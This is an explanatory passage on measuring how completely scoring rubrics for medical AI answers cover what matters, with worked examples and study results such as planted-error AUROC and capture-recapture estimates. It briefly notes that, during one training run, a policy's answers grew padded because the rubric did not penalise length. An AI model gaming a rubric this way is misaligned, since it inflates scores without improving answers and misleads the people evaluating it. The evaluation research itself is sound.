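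That result calls for some caution because the panel was simulated and the rubrics are short. They average about 15 criteria, and a correlation over so few items varies a lot by chance. The average correlation was about 0.2. If the true correlation were 0.2 in every rubric, chance alone would push roughly a quarter of the measured correlations below zero, or about 12 of the 48. So the study gives good evidence that the rubric writers' weights followed the panel's votes only loosely, but weak evidence that particular writers' priorities were the reverse of the panel's.

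The researchers also calculated that a response failing only the lowest-weighted criterion the panel considered essential can still keep, on average, 95% of the full score. A fault that no criterion mentions doesn't lower the score at all.

### A score of 0.83 with 30% unchecked

The statistic that comes closest to coverage is *representativeness*. Five simulated experts read the task, without the rubric, and propose objectives for a good answer. The system merges these into one list and gives each objective $j$ an importance $W_j$, with all the importances adding up to 1. The experts then rate how relevant each criterion is to each objective. Weighting those ratings by the criteria's points gives $A_j$, the share of the rubric's attention that goes to objective $j$. The score is

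$$1 - \text{JSD}(W \,\|\, A), \qquad \text{JSD} = \tfrac12\sum_j W_j \log_2\frac{W_j}{M_j} + \tfrac12\sum_j A_j \log_2\frac{A_j}{M_j}$$

where $M_j$ is the average of $W_j$ and $A_j$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD, is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

Suppose an answer about painkillers has three objectives: the right choice of drug (importance 0.4), the warning symptoms (0.3) and correct doses (0.3). A rubric puts 0.6 of its weight on the drug, 0.4 on the symptoms and none on doses. The averages $M_j$ are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15. The first sum comes to 0.105 and the second to 0.235, so the divergence is 0.17 and the score is 0.83. The score is fairly high even though the rubric doesn't check doses, which account for 30% of the total importance.

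The score also doesn't distinguish an omission from poor weighting. A rubric that checks all three objectives but weights them 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 also gets 0.83. The rubric with the omission would not penalize a false dose at all, while this one would penalize it slightly.

Because the $A_j$ always add up to 1, the score reflects only the proportion of a rubric given to each objective, not how thoroughly the rubric checks it. Deleting criteria at random leaves fewer for every objective but keeps the proportions roughly the same. That probably explains why deleting half the criteria changed representativeness by only 0.38 standard deviations, the same amount as making criteria rigid or hackable.

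A simpler measure would be the total importance of the objectives that no criterion addresses, which is 0.3 for the first rubric and 0 for the second. The method already produces everything needed to calculate it. But this measure still depends on the list of objectives. If none of the simulated experts mentions doses, the other two objectives have importances of 0.57 and 0.43, and the first rubric scores above 0.99.

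### Planting errors and watching the score

Coverage can also be tested without analyzing the wording of the criteria, by adding a known error to a response and checking whether the score changes. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, had OpenAI's o3 answer questions from three medical benchmarks. Another model then inserted one error into each answer, drawn from a list of 13 types that included wrong doses, missed contraindications, fabricated evidence and false reassurance. The researchers scored both versions with the benchmark's own rubric. The model inserting the errors never saw the criteria, so it couldn't choose errors based on whether the rubric covered them.

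Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors, medical students and physiotherapists, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, the reviewer judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The most common result on all three benchmarks was a tie. The researchers summarize the results as

$$\text{AUROC} = \text{share of pairs the original wins} + \tfrac12 \times \text{share of ties}$$

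A rubric gets 1 if it always detects the error and 0.5 if it never does. HealthBench's rubrics got 0.599, and HealthBench Professional's got close to 0.5. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 types of error. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the types the rubrics detected least often, although the clinicians agreed that these could change treatment.

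Unlike the content validity ratio, this measure changes when criteria are removed. In a separate experiment on 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers, Farrow and colleagues used detailed rubrics written by a model that had access to the relevant facts. On the hardest pairs, removing the criteria that check specific facts lowered the AUROC from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%.

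A tie can also mean that a criterion covered the error and the judge missed it. Ties were also the most common result for two other judges on a set of HealthBench pairs, so one weak judge doesn't explain them. Many of the planted errors were detectable, since a fact checker with web search picked out the error as a claim and found it unsupported in about 78% of 380 tied pairs. It also objected to something in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody checked whether those objections were right.

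Planting errors gives trainers a detection rate for each kind of fault. If a rubric catches 60% of missed contraindications but only 5% of wrong doses, the trainer knows to add criteria about doses. But the method measures only the kinds of faults the trainer plants. Farrow and colleagues don't claim that their 13 types are exhaustive, and padding isn't one of them.

### Counting the complaints that match no criterion

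Experts can criticize an answer without first listing everything that matters, so their complaints can help measure what a rubric covers. Suppose physicians who haven't seen the rubrics read 50 answers and write 200 complaints. If 120 of these match a criterion, the rubrics cover 60% of the complaints, and rubric writers can use the other 80 to draft new criteria.

This remains a proposal. The nearest precedent is how Aich and colleagues developed RIFT. Three experts first wrote free-form critiques of rubrics without a list of defects. In later rounds, they labeled more rubrics using the current list of defects and wrote down any problem it didn't cover. They stopped after 85 rubrics and 255 sets of annotations, when new rubrics no longer produced new types of problem. Measuring coverage would require critiques of answers rather than rubrics.

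The same stopping rule would suit a rubric, but it would catch common faults more reliably than rare ones. A fault that appears in one answer in a thousand has about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50 answers. The result also depends on whether all complaints count equally. If ten physicians complain about length and one notices a fatal dose, a simple count gives length ten times the weight of the fatal dose.

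### Ratings that the criteria can't explain

An overall rating can reflect qualities that the expert never puts into words. With enough rated answers, a trainer could calculate how much of the variation in experts' ratings the criteria explain:

$$\text{rating} = b_0 + \sum_k b_k\, g_k + \text{residual}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$, and the $b_k$ are the weights that best fit the ratings. The share of variation explained, $R^2$, is 1 if the criteria account for the ratings completely.

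Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, fitted such a model to RiceChem, a set of 1,240 student answers to four chemistry questions, to recover the criteria's weights, which the dataset doesn't include. The criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variation in the teaching assistants' scores on three of the four questions. But the weights came out close to whole numbers, which suggests that the assistants had calculated their scores by adding up points for the same criteria. The close fit therefore doesn't show that the rubrics covered nearly everything that makes a chemistry answer good.

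Testing coverage properly requires raters who don't use the rubric, and such a test has only been proposed for expert-written training rubrics. Disagreement among raters also limits the $R^2$ a rubric can reach. If differences in quality account for 70% of the variation in ratings and noise for the rest, even a perfect rubric could reach an $R^2$ of only 0.70. An $R^2$ of 0.42 would then mean that the criteria explain 60% of the explainable variation. The rest of that variation would come from judge errors and combinations of qualities that a weighted sum can't express, as well as from missing criteria. RiceChem had about 300 answers per question, many more than raters usually score for a single medical prompt.

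A high $R^2$ can also be misleading. If the answers that meet the most criteria also happen to be the most accurate, the criteria will seem to explain accuracy even though none of them checks it. Training can remove this correlation, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, where the rubric's verdict on a pair of answers barely predicted the overall verdict.

Which quality the experts judge also matters. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares automated scores, including the share of HealthBench criteria met, with clinicians' judgments of completeness. These rubrics reward completeness most, so close agreement would be weak evidence that the scores reflect false statements or padding.

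Choices between two answers are easier to collect than ratings. Tkachenko and colleagues count how often people preferred the answer with the higher rubric score, but only for pairs whose scores differ by more than 0.10. This margin keeps small judge errors from affecting the result, but it also excludes pairs that tie because the rubric omits something. For example, Response C covers the same points as Response B without the false dose, yet both score 1.0, so a preference for C would not be counted. A measure of coverage should count such pairs separately, because a clear preference between answers with equal scores means that either the judge made a mistake or the rubric lacks something people care about.

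### What two independent authors leave unlisted

Suppose two physicians, working separately, each list the faults that an answer to the painkiller question might contain. One lists 12 and the other 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. The first physician thought of 6 of the second one's 10 faults, or 60%. If that is also the share of all faults that the first physician thinks of, then 12 is 60% of the total, and there are 20 faults:

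$$\text{total} \approx \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

The two lists together contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 faults, or 80% of the estimated total, so about four are missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Of the methods here, only this one estimates how many faults nobody has named.

The estimate is rough because the lists are so short. If the physicians had shared four faults, the estimated total would be 30, and if they had shared eight, it would be 15.

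The larger problem is that the calculation assumes the two authors miss faults independently, and physicians with similar training don't. Suppose there are 40 possible faults. Ten are obvious, and each physician has a 90% chance of listing each one. The other 30 are obscure, and the chance is 10%. On average, each list has 12 faults, 8.4 of them shared, so the calculation gives a total of about 17. The combined list of 15.6 faults covers 91% of that estimate but only 39% of the actual 40. Two language models with similar training data would probably miss even more of the same faults, so a better pair might be a physician and a pharmacist, or a physician and a patient.

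Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a rubric, but some existing material could be used to make one. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians and a language model write rubrics for notes on the same patient visits. The study compares how the clinicians' and the model's rubrics rank the notes. Someone could also match the criteria one by one and count how many overlap.

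### Why physicians' own answers score low

If a rubric covers what makes an answer good, experts' answers should score well on it. Zheng and colleagues had physicians at leading Chinese hospitals answer 285 cases from their benchmark, and other physicians graded the answers. On average, an answer met 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%.

GPT-5.1, which grades more strictly than the physicians, judged that eleven language models met 40% to 52% of the criteria on the full benchmark. Two groups of physicians graded the same models' answers to 250 cases and judged that they met 51% and 54% of the criteria. The two samples contain different cases, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the physicians' answers were further behind than the published scores imply. The choice of cases doesn't explain the gap, since the benchmark's developers had removed cases on which earlier models did well.

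Length is a likely reason. For *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, clinicians independently answered each question in 94 words on average, compared with 200 to 500 for a typical model. HealthBench rubrics are hard to satisfy in so few words. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) uses them to grade 3,474 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria, 70% describe content that an answer should include, or about eight items per answer. A 94-word answer would have 11 or 12 words for each item.

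A short answer gains no points on HealthBench for being free of errors, because avoiding a fault only prevents a deduction. A physician who writes three correct sentences gets no points for leaving out nine more that a model might have got wrong.

Physicians can score low even when a rubric omits nothing. They lose points on criteria the rubric lists, and some of those failures are real. A physician writing a quick answer for a study may leave out a warning the patient needs. Other failures may come from criteria that require more than a patient can use. The low score reflects an omission only if the physicians' answers have merits that no criterion rewards, such as brevity or a clear sense of what matters most.

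A blind comparison could distinguish between these explanations. Other physicians would choose between a colleague's answer and a model's without seeing the rubric. Where they preferred the colleague's answer despite its lower score, they would give their reason, and someone would check whether any criterion in the rubric matches it. Zheng and colleagues had the answers but used them to set a threshold. Their "coverage score" gives no credit to a response that meets fewer than ten criteria. It measures how much of the rubric a response covers, so it would not reveal that a rubric leaves out half of what matters.

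### The reference list has gaps too

Each of these measures compares the rubric with another source, whether simulated experts, a catalogue of errors, complaints, preferences or a second author. If a fault is missing from both the rubric and that source, the measure overstates the rubric's coverage.

Published guidelines seem like a more solid reference, but they cover only part of response quality. *GAPS* takes each of its positive and negative criteria from guidelines and the evidence behind them, so readers can trace where a criterion came from. But guidelines deal with medical decisions and rarely mention padding or overconfidence. They also don't address some of the medical criteria in HealthBench Professional, so those criteria would add nothing to coverage if guidelines were the standard.

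The importance of a fault also changes as the policy trains. Before Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, a physician collecting complaints would have had little reason to mention length, but by the end padding was the most visible fault. A rubric that ignored length would have lost coverage during the run even though the rubric itself had not changed. Measuring coverage only once, on answers from the untrained model, would miss that loss, so the complaints and comparisons need to come from the policy's own answers at several checkpoints.
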